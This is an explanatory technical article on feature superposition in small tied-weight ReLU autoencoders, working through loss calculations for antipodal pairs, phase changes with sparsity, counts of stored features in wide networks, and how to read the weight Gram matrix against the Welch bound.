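# Feature superposition in small ReLU autoencoders over the course of training

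## What is the network, and what counts as a feature?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a list of numbers through a narrow middle layer and then produces an approximate copy of the list. A typical one in this literature takes in 20 numbers, reduces them to 5 in the middle layer and outputs 20. Its inputs are synthetic random numbers, most of them zero, generated by a procedure that the experimenter chose. Because few inputs are non-zero at once, the network can learn to recover more than 5 of the 20 approximately. It does this by having the inputs share the five middle numbers, which researchers call superposition.

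Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard described the experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their field was interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside trained networks. The obvious method is to examine neurons one at a time. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout, but many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network holds more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Nobody could check this directly in a large network, because nobody had a list of its features, but in a toy network the experimenter chooses the features.

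Elhage and colleagues also had a safety motive. They argued that if researchers could enumerate every feature in a model, they would be much closer to showing that certain kinds of harmful computation are absent from it. Superposition makes this harder because a list of neurons is then no longer a list of features. They were cautious about extending the toy results, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

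Compressed sensing, an older branch of mathematics, studies when a list of numbers can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, given that most entries are zero. The toy network tackles a similar problem, but it has only one matrix multiplication and one very simple non-linear step, while compressed sensing algorithms can use any amount of computation. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results soon after seeing them, and the same network is still the standard object of study in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

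### The data

Each input x is a list of n numbers, each drawn independently. The number x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that it is non-zero is the activity probability, p = 1 − S. With n = 20 and S = 0.9, an input has two non-zero entries on average, and about one input in eight is all zeros.

The experimenter also gives each x_i an importance I_i, which sets how heavily the loss weights an error on it. In the first experiments, importance fell by a constant factor, I_i = 0.7^i, so the tenth number was about 4% as important as the first. In many later experiments, every importance was 1.

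The zeros and the importances are based on guesses about real data. Many feature values are zero because most patches of an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Importances vary because some properties help with a task far more than others. Elhage and colleagues call the even spread between 0 and 1 arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

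### The network and its training

The first half of the network compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

W is a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is called the direction of feature i. It is the hidden vector when x_i is 1 and all other inputs are 0. If x_i is 0.5 instead, the hidden vector points the same way but is half as long. If several features are active, the hidden vector is the sum of their individual vectors.

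The second half reverses the process with the same weights:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of n biases (one learned constant per output), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Output by output, in the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it, this is

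x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, which is feature i multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum after it is the interference from all the other features. Each of these is multiplied by the dot product of its direction with feature i's direction, which is zero when the two are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and negative when it is more. The matrix of all these dot products, WᵀW, is called the Gram matrix, and researchers plot it.

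The loss measures how bad the copy is:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it uses a batch of inputs to compute which direction to change each weight and bias to reduce the loss, then changes them all slightly at once. It repeats this thousands of times, drawing new inputs each time.

With 20 inputs and 5 hidden dimensions, the network has only 120 parameters (100 weights and 20 biases), few enough to examine every one.

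### Why compression and reconstruction share one matrix

Elhage and colleagues tied the matrix that reconstructs the input to the one that compresses it, mainly so that each feature would have a single direction. With separate matrices, the network would write each feature along one direction and read it along another, and it would be unclear which to call the feature's direction. Tying the matrices also has some mathematical justification, because when the feature directions are at right angles and of length 1, reading along the writing direction returns exactly the value that went in. They expected the trained directions to come close enough to this for tied matrices to work, and in practice they did work.

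In the simplest case, a linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit, the best tied solution is as good as the best untied one, as Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) note in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. When unit-length directions overlap, however, tying the weights can increase the error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that if n such directions are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions and read out without a ReLU, a tied readout has n/m times the squared error of the best separate readout. For five directions arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions, that is two and a half times the error. Tying the weights therefore makes the network easier to read but leaves more interference for the ReLU and the biases to handle.

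### What happens without the ReLU

The natural baseline is the same network without the ReLU, so that x' = WᵀWx + b. It behaves like principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few directions along which data vary most and discards the others. Prieto and colleagues trace the equivalence to 1989 work by Baldi and Hornik. In the toy data every feature varies equally and independently, so importance determines which features the linear network keeps. It gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. For each dropped feature, the bias supplies the average value as a best guess.

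To see why it never pays to squeeze in more, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks, which gives a loss of roughly

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum penalizes failing to store features, and the second penalizes overlap between them. Because the dot product is squared, the penalty for an overlap is the same whether it is positive or negative.

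With two equally important features and one hidden dimension, storing the first feature and dropping the second, W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 1. Storing both at full strength in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], brings the first sum to zero, but the second sum counts the overlap of −1 twice, once for each output. The total is 2, so dropping a feature gives the lower loss. Making the features rarer does not change this, because it shrinks both losses in the same proportion. Elhage and colleagues accordingly report that the linear solution is the same at every sparsity level, though training may not always reach it. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, 2026) shows that some starting weights leave large linear autoencoders with tied weights trapped away from the PCA optimum.

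When importances are equal, a linear network can finish training with overlapping feature directions without storing any more features. In the two-feature example, W = [0.71, 0.71] has a loss of 1, the same as storing one feature and dropping the other. The hidden number is then a blend from which the two features can't be separated. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows more generally that plain linear autoencoders learn the space spanned by the top principal directions but cannot learn the directions themselves. With equal importances, even the choice of space is arbitrary.

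### Features and neurons

In these experiments, a feature is one coordinate of the input, as the experimenter decides before training. Feature 7, for example, is x_7. Features are much harder to define outside the toy setting. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively favored the third, and the toy data are based on it. The input x represents the neurons of an imagined larger network, with one feature per neuron, and the small network has to store their values in fewer dimensions.

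*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes this as "a controlled but artificial setting", which seems fair. The features of a trained language model are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights.

Superposition is also easy to confuse with polysemantic neurons, which it was meant to explain. Suppose two features occupy two hidden dimensions, one each, in directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each hidden number responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and reversing the rotation restores the original directions. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that the responses of single neurons depend on the choice of axes, whereas the dot products between feature directions do not. Olah (2023)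 had earlier set such rotated codes aside in *Distributed Representations* as a trivial sense of "distributed".

This point applies especially to the toy autoencoder, because its hidden layer has no ReLU. Rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the outputs and the loss stay the same too. Which hidden number responds to which feature therefore depends on chance in the starting weights. Polysemantic neurons also don't show that a network has too few neurons for its features. Shi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and co-authors in which random starting weights led several features to settle on one neuron even though there were enough neurons for all of them.

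### What counts as superposition

The simplest definition of superposition is that there are more features than dimensions. This definition is still used, for example in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Elhage and colleagues also defined it formally: a representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, meaning that multiplication by it cannot be undone. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because WᵀW is never invertible when m is smaller than n. It therefore also includes a linear network that keeps five features and discards fifteen.

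It helps to count only the features that the network represents, which are those whose directions have appreciable length. *Emergent phases of superposition* explains that the directions of up to m represented features can all be at right angles to each other, but with more than m, some must overlap. A feature's direction can have length and overlap with others without the feature being readable, as the blend of two features showed.

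Prieto and colleagues therefore state two conditions, and the survey by Shi and colleagues adopts them. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set (their dot product is not zero), and
2. a single decoder can recover every feature in the set from the hidden vector, with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

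A decoder is any rule for turning the hidden vector back into feature values, and ε is a tolerance the researcher picks. R² is the share of a feature's variation that the decoder recovers. It is 1 when recovery is perfect and 0 when the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. The first condition rules out the rotated code, and the second rules out the blend.

The two conditions don't require there to be more features than dimensions. Two features at 60 degrees to each other in a plane satisfy both, even though the plane has enough dimensions to store them without overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. This number must exceed 1 for superposition in the sense that made it interesting.

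The decoder can affect how well features are recovered from the hidden layer. Shi and colleagues consider two on/off features represented in opposite directions along one dimension, an arrangement that the linear network did not use. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are on and cancel out. Its R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the feature is on. This is about 0.95 when each feature is on 5% of the time, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5, however rare the features are.

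## Why does it store more features than it has dimensions, and how many?

Two features can share one hidden dimension and both remain readable, as the on/off pair showed. Gradient descent lowers the loss and has no target for the number of features, so superposition appears only where it reduces the error. The smallest network where this can happen has two features and one hidden dimension.

### Two features in one dimension

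Suppose both features have importance 1 and are active with probability p, with active values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weight matrix then has two entries.

One option is to store the first feature and drop the second, W = [1, 0]. The first output is exact. The second output is always the average value of x_2, p/2, which its bias supplies. What remains is the variance of x_2. Since x_2² averages p/3, the loss is

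L_drop = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with both biases at zero. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. The hidden number is x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, the hidden number is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which match the inputs exactly. The outputs also match if only the second feature is active, or if neither is.

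The pair fails when both features are active. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, the hidden number is 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p². The loss is therefore

L_pair = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

| Activity probability p | One feature dropped | Antipodal pair |
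|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.3 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and below that the pair has the lower loss. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever it is active, so the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to p, while sharing a dimension causes an error only when both features are active together, so that loss shrinks in proportion to p². At p = 0.1, the pair's loss is about nine times smaller.

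The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the same pair costs twice as much as dropping a feature, however rare the features are.

The figure of 4/7 depends on how the active values are distributed. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for on/off features, which always equal 1 when active. In their analysis, the loss is p for dropping a feature and 2p² for storing the pair, so the two are equal at p = 1/2. This assumes the dropped feature's output is fixed at zero. If the output is set to the feature's average instead, the loss from dropping it is p − p², and the two losses are equal at p = 1/3. On/off features must be rarer than evenly spread ones for the pair to have the lower loss, because two active on/off features cancel completely, while two values between 0 and 1 usually leave a remainder.

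The weights [1, −1] are also not quite optimal. At p = 0.1, lengthening both directions slightly, to a squared length of 1.014, lowers the loss from 0.00333 to 0.00332. The crossing at 4/7 is therefore close to the true boundary but not exactly on it.

### Inputs with one active feature

With n features there are many more cases, but it helps to sort the inputs by how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss this way:

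L = (1−p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1−p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + … + pⁿ L_n

Here L_k adds up the average losses for every possible choice of k active features. When p is small enough, the first two terms dominate. L_0 is the loss on an input of all zeros, and it is zero unless some bias is positive. The term that matters is L_1:

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫ (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫ ReLU((W_i · W_j) x + b_j)² dx

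Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first sum is the error on the output of the one active feature. With zero bias and importance 1, each feature's term is (1 − ‖W_i‖²)²/3. This falls from 1/3 when the network has not stored the feature to 0 when the feature's direction has length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this reduction in error the feature benefit.

The second sum is interference, the error in the other outputs, which should all be zero. If the active feature's direction has a positive dot product c with another feature's direction, that other feature's output is too high, which adds c²/3 to the loss. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU turns the negative input into zero, which is correct. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, whereas in the linear network it added as much as positive interference.

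Only a limited number of features can take advantage of this. In m dimensions, at most 2m non-zero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative. An antipodal pair along each of m perpendicular axes reaches that limit. Since pairs on different axes do not interfere, a network with 2m features and m such pairs has a loss of m × p²/3. If it stored only m features, its loss would be m × (p/3 − p²/4), so the two losses are again equal at p = 4/7.

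With more than 2m stored features, some overlaps have to be positive, but storing more can still lower L_1. Suppose a new feature has a dot product of 0.3 with four others and no positive overlap with the rest. With zero biases, storing it adds 2 × 4 × 0.09/3 = 0.24 to L_1, where the factor of 2 is there because the new feature disturbs the outputs of the other four and they disturb its output. Leaving the feature out would add about 0.33. Small negative biases can further reduce the loss from positive overlaps.

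This reasoning is only a rough guide when several features are often active at once. With 20 features and p = 0.1, 27% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 61% have two or more. At p = 0.01, 17% have exactly one, under 2% have two or more, and most have none. Interference from several active features can add up and distort the outputs of the active features themselves. Elhage and colleagues note that their trained networks often limit this interference by arranging features so that only a few interfere with any given one.

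### What training finds in the smallest networks

To see whether gradient descent reaches these solutions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension over a grid of settings. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability that each feature was active, from 1 down to 0.01. For each setting, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They colored each point on the grid by whether the second feature was missing, in superposition, or alone in the hidden dimension. For comparison, they made a second diagram from formulas for the losses of W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1].

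Both diagrams have a region of superposition with what appears to be a sharp boundary. The calculation above shows roughly where it should be. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, the antipodal pair costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair is better when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

This gives 4/7 when the two features are equally important, 0.44 when the second is half as important as the first, and 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. A less important feature has to be rarer before storing it is worth the damage to the more important one. If the second feature is more important, the same rule applies with the roles swapped.

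Elhage and colleagues describe the boundary as a first-order phase change. The loss of the best solution is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly because a different solution becomes the best. In the equal-importance case, the slope of the lowest loss drops from 0.38 to 0.05 as p rises past 4/7, and the best weights jump from [1, −1] to a solution with one feature missing.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature network exactly, without biases. When both features were important and often active, he found another solution, with both weights near 0.71. The hidden number is then the blend of two features that appeared among the linear solutions, and McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Without biases, it has a lower loss than dropping a feature. Each output is the average of the two inputs, and the total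 loss is p/3 − p²/4. Dropping a feature gives the same loss with the right bias, but the loss rises to p/3 without a bias to supply the dropped feature's average value.

McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly between some of the solutions, which explains a blurry area in the trained diagram near the point where its three regions meet. Only the change from the antipodal pair to the confused feature appeared to be a jump. For some settings, the loss had two separate minima, and sometimes a much smaller range of starting weights led to the better one. Shi and colleagues caution that neither diagram necessarily shows the best possible solution, because the trained diagram shows where training ended up and the other compares a few solutions picked by hand.

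Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third. They calculated the loss of four solutions:

- drop the third feature
- drop one of the other two
- store the third feature opposite one of the others
- store the other two opposite each other and give the third its own dimension

The diagrams again showed sharp changes. The choice between the last two follows from the loss from a pair, which is p²/6 times the summed importance of its members. The pair with the lowest loss leaves out the most important feature, so that feature gets its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues did not calculate the loss of a solution in which all three features overlap.

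### Twenty features in five dimensions

The same trade-off explains the results of Elhage and colleagues' first experiment, which used 20 features, 5 hidden dimensions and importances falling as 0.7^i. They trained a linear network and several ReLU networks at different levels of sparsity. When every feature was always active, the ReLU network, like the linear one, stored only the five most important features. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in antipodal pairs. The less important features began sharing dimensions while the most important ones still had their own. In the sparsest data, all the features were in superposition, and positive overlaps and negative biases appeared.

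The two-feature formula suggests why the less important features share dimensions first and the most important ones last. To store the sixth feature, the network has to put it in a dimension with another. Storing it opposite the fifth, which is only slightly more important, is better than dropping it once p is below about 0.51. Storing it opposite the first, which is six times as important, is better than dropping it only when p is below about 0.24.

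A larger version, with 80 features, 20 hidden dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, gave results that Elhage and colleagues describe as essentially a rescaled copy of these. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a replication in which networks stored 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20. Both counts are more than twice the number of dimensions, so some of the overlaps must be positive. In the 5-dimensional network, the average absolute cosine between two stored directions was 0.33, which corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees. The replication used a single random seed, so it does not show how much the counts vary between runs.

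### How many features fit in a large network?

To measure how many features a network stores per dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at a range of sparsity levels. They counted the stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since a stored feature contributes about 1 and a missing one about 0. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, the number stored depended little on how many were available, and it doubled when the number of hidden dimensions doubled. The number stored per dimension rose as the features became rarer, but it stayed at two over a wide range of sparsity, in which the network used antipodal pairs.

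Compressed sensing gives a ceiling. To recover a list of n numbers of which k are non-zero, one needs a number of measurements of at least the order of k log(n/k). In the toy data, k is about pn, so m must be at least of the order of np log(1/p). Turned around, the number of features per dimension can be at most of the order of

n/m ~ 1 / (p log(1/p))

Using natural logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant factor, the bound is about 4 at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. For a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to m. Elhage and colleagues saw this as good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, though they noted that the bound allows a lot of it when features are very rare.

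The bound applies to any method of recovery, but it does not show how many features this network stores when trained. Lihao Guo, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT investigated that in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They made all features equally important and equally likely to be active, and varied the number of hidden dimensions, which they call the width. Their main experiment had 10,000 features, with an average of E = 50 active at once, so p was 0.005. They drew active values uniformly from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies the loss by four but does not change which solution is best. They trained each network for 30,000 steps. The results hardly varied in the settings they repeated with ten seeds.

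In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, even though all 10,000 had the same statistics. The stored features had directions of nearly equal length, of order 1, and the rest had directions of almost no length. Guo, Liu and Gore call this partial representation. As they increased the width, the network stored more features, until every feature had a direction of about the same length (full representation).

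To count the stored features, they used the participation ratio

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If k directions have the same length and the others have length zero, r equals k. Directions of intermediate length count for less than one each. For example, lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5 give r = 2.45.

In the main experiment, r was above m at every width, so even the partial networks were using superposition. The two-feature calculation shows why superposition helps. Start with m features, each in its own dimension, and store one more in the direction opposite to one of them. This removes p/3 − p²/4 of loss and adds p²/3, on the original scale of 0 to 1. For identical, independent features with p below 4/7, a network that gives every stored feature its own dimension can therefore always lower its loss by storing another.

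### Why identical features split into two groups

Every stored feature interferes a little with the others, and *Emergent phases of superposition* approximates this interference as Gaussian noise. If the network stores r features in m dimensions and r is much larger than m, the squared cosine between two feature directions averages about 1/m. The noise on each output grows with the number of other stored features that are active, and therefore with r. The total error sums this noise over r outputs, so it grows as r².

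Write f for the fraction of features stored, and measure the loss relative to that of a network that stores nothing. For the distribution used in the experiment, with E much larger than 1 but much smaller than n, the approximation becomes

L(f) ≈ (1 − f) + (m_0/m) f², where m_0 = ½ E log(n/E)

The first term is the loss from the missing features, and the second is the interference among the stored ones. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, m_0 is about 132. At that width, storing every feature gives a loss of 1, the same as storing none. Storing half gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The best solution is to store half the features and drop the rest, even though they are all identical.

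The best fraction rises in proportion to the width and reaches 1 at the critical width,

m* = E log(n/E)

which is about 265 here. This is twice m_0, because storing the last few features also adds interference to all the others. The formula is only a limiting estimate. In the experiment, Guo, Liu and Gore treated networks with 350 or more dimensions as fully represented, which puts about 29 features in each dimension at a width of 350. The simple formula also predicts a constant number of stored features per dimension below the critical width, whereas the measured number peaked near the transition. They attribute the discrepancy to log(n/E) not being large enough in any experiment they could run. Solving their approximation numerically, without taking the limit, matched the measured counts well.

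The critical width matches the compressed sensing bound up to a constant factor, even though the network uses a much simpler decoder. When features are sparse and numerous, the network therefore stores as many as any decoder could recover, up to that constant factor.

The loss behaves differently on the two sides of the critical width. Well below it, nearly all the error comes from missing features. The loss is about 4E/(3n), or 0.0067 in this experiment, and adding dimensions helps only slowly. Well above it, the error comes from interference, and the loss is approximately

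L ≈ (2E² / 3mn) log(n/E)

Doubling the width then halves the loss, while doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. For a width of 1,000, the formula gives 0.0009. (These losses are averages over the n outputs, not sums.)

Unlike the switch in the two-feature network, this transition is continuous, and the fraction of features stored rises steadily to 1. Each feature is still either stored or not, and the fraction rises because more and more features become stored.

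Equally common features are unrealistic, so Guo, Liu and Gore also tried activity probabilities that fell as a power of the feature's rank. The network stored the most common features first and the rarest last. Representing all the features then required more dimensions, but the loss was lower because common features got a larger share of the space. When the probabilities were very uneven, falling as the square of the rank, the lengths varied smoothly from feature to feature and no longer formed two distinct groups.

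### How much depends on the ReLU?

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research repeated the phase diagrams with other output functions and reported, in a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, that they looked quite different. Shi and colleagues describe 2022 work by Scherlis and co-authors on a related model with a quadratic loss and features that average zero. In that model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing begins below p = 0.6. A feature can also have high kurtosis without ever being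 exactly zero, so sparsity is not always the right measure.

The account of large networks above relies on an approximation, but there are proofs for a network closely related to the toy one. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as cubing, removed the biases, and let the features take positive and negative values symmetrically. Cubing suppresses interference differently from the ReLU, by shrinking small numbers much more than large ones. An overlap of 0.3 becomes 0.027, while a signal of 1 stays at 1.

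They measured how much the best weights can reduce the loss compared with an output of all zeros. If the stored features do not overlap, the reduction is of the order of p × m, as it is for any linear network. With a power q and overlapping features, they proved that the reduction is at most of the order of p × m^q, and that some weights achieve this when p is below m^(−q). With cubing and 10 hidden dimensions, that means storing about 1,000 features instead of 10, if each is active less than once in 1,000 inputs. On average, no more than one stored feature is then active at a time, which is when the one-active term of the loss dominates.

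For more common features, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's upper and lower bounds do not match, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In numerical tests with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the reduction was proportional to p when features were very rare, as the proof requires, but the results for more common features were inconclusive. The proof relies on an elaborate set of nearly perpendicular directions, built algebraically from finite fields. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured, and they list the form of the solutions training reaches as an open problem.

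## What does the weight Gram matrix show?

Researchers plot a trained network's Gram matrix, G = WᵀW, to see which solution the network has reached. The plot is a grid of colored cells with one row and one column per feature, usually with the biases drawn as a strip beside it.

Each entry, G_ij = W_i · W_j, is a weight in the output formula given earlier. A feature j with value x_j adds G_ij x_j to output i, before the bias and the ReLU. Row i therefore lists how much each feature adds to output i per unit of its value, and column j lists how much feature j adds to each output. Each diagonal entry, G_ii, is the squared length of feature i's direction. The matrix is symmetric, so feature 3 adds the same amount per unit to output 8 as feature 8 adds to output 3.

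Two small examples show what to look for. Both have directions of length 1 in two hidden dimensions. In the first, four features point to the corners of a square, numbered in order around it:

```
 1    0   -1    0
 0    1    0   -1
-1    0    1    0
 0   -1    0    1
```

Each feature is at right angles to its two neighbors and opposite the fourth, so the square consists of two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes.

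In the second, five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbors are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.309, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809:

```
 1.000   0.309  -0.809  -0.809   0.309
 0.309   1.000   0.309  -0.809  -0.809
-0.809   0.309   1.000   0.309  -0.809
-0.809  -0.809   0.309   1.000   0.309
 0.309  -0.809  -0.809   0.309   1.000
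```

If only the first feature is active, at 0.5, the five outputs receive half of the first column: 0.5, 0.155, −0.405, −0.405 and 0.155. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers. With zero biases, the second and fifth outputs are then wrong by 0.155 each. (Trained pentagons have slightly longer directions and negative biases, which reduce this error.)

### Why plot G and not W?

W is the smaller matrix. With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions it has 100 entries, against 400 in G. But, as noted earlier, rotating the hidden layer changes W and leaves G and the outputs the same. Elhage and colleagues give the reason in one line. If O is any rotation, then

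(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because OᵀO is the identity matrix.

For example, an antipodal pair in a plane might have the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Rotating both by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). This changes every entry of W, but G still has 1s on the diagonal and −1s off it. Two training runs can therefore reach the same solution with weight matrices that look unrelated. Conversely, if two weight matrices of the same shape have the same G, one is a rotation or reflection of the other. G and the biases together determine every output of the network, and W adds only the choice of axes.

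This depends on the hidden layer having no ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also trained a variant with a ReLU there, which makes the axes of the hidden space matter. They plotted W directly for that variant and found that many hidden units each represented a single feature.

G depends on the order in which the features are listed. Elhage and colleagues sorted them from most to least important, but equally important features have no natural order. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. Listed in that order, the features produce a G with a three-by-three block, a two-by-two block and zeros everywhere else. Shuffling the features scatters these numbers over the grid and hides the blocks,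 but doesn't change the geometry. If a plot shows no blocks, sorting the features by which ones overlap may reveal them.

Reordering the features rearranges the entries of G but does not change its eigenvalues. In this example, the eigenvalues are 2 for the pair, 1.5 twice for the triangle, and 0 twice. Ivanov and colleagues prefer to analyze WWᵀ, a smaller m-by-m matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. Reordering the features does not affect WWᵀ, but rotating the hidden layer changes its entries.

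### How much overlap is unavoidable?

If G were the identity matrix and the biases were zero, the network would copy every input perfectly. G cannot be the identity when there are more features than dimensions. A short calculation gives the least possible overlap among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where n is larger than m.

1. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so they add up to n. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal, so they also add up to n.
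2. At most m of the eigenvalues are non-zero, because the directions lie in only m dimensions.
3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For m numbers with a total of n, the sum of squares is smallest when each is n/m. It is then n²/m.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of that sum. The squares of the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries must therefore add up to at least n²/m − n.

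Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in work on signals. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) traces it to the same counting of dimensions. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.375. The pentagon attains it, since each row has two squared overlaps of 0.095 and two of 0.655, which average 0.375. No other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane therefore has less total squared overlap. The square also attains its bound, which is 1/3. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states the condition for equality, which is that the directions form a "tight frame". In a tight frame, all m non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so the directions cover every part of the hidden space equally.

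Another version of the bound applies to the single largest overlap, which must be at least the square root of the same expression, or 0.612 for five directions in a plane. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.809, which is above this minimum. Reaching the minimum would require all the overlaps to be the same size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that this is possible only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2, which allows three directions in a plane but not five. The pentagon's largest overlap is still the lowest possible for five directions in a plane, because any five lines through a point in a plane include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809.

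Untrained weights also come close to these minimum levels. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For five directions in a plane, this is 0.5, compared with the minimum of 0.375. For 400 directions in 30 dimensions, it is 0.0333, compared with a minimum of 0.0309. A random matrix with directions of length 1 would show about as much off-diagonal color as the best possible arrangement. In the five-dimensional replication described earlier, the average absolute cosine was 0.33, compared with an expected 0.375 for random directions.

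Larger trained networks also follow the Welch bound. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks in which some features were much more common than others, using a modified optimizer that pulled the length of each feature's direction toward 1. Among features with directions longer than 1, squared overlap fell as the network widened, roughly as the bound predicts. We therefore can't learn what training has done from off-diagonal color alone.

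### What does the pattern add?

The bound applies only to features whose directions have length 1. A network can avoid overlap by storing m features at right angles and dropping the rest, as the linear network does. Its G then has m bright cells on the diagonal and no others. The first sign of superposition is more than m diagonal cells close to 1, which forces some features to overlap.

The signs of the overlaps also matter. If the square's G had +1 wherever it now has −1, features 1 and 3 would share one direction, and features 2 and 4 another. The squared entries would not change and the matrix would still attain the Welch bound, but no decoder could distinguish feature 1 from feature 3.

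Less extreme changes of sign also affect the error. Reversing the direction of one feature in the pentagon changes its overlaps with the other features from 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309 to −0.309, 0.809, 0.809 and −0.309. When only that feature is active and the biases are zero, only the positive overlaps cause errors in the other outputs. The sum of their squares rises from 0.19 to 1.31, so the error is about seven times larger, although the total squared overlap has not changed.

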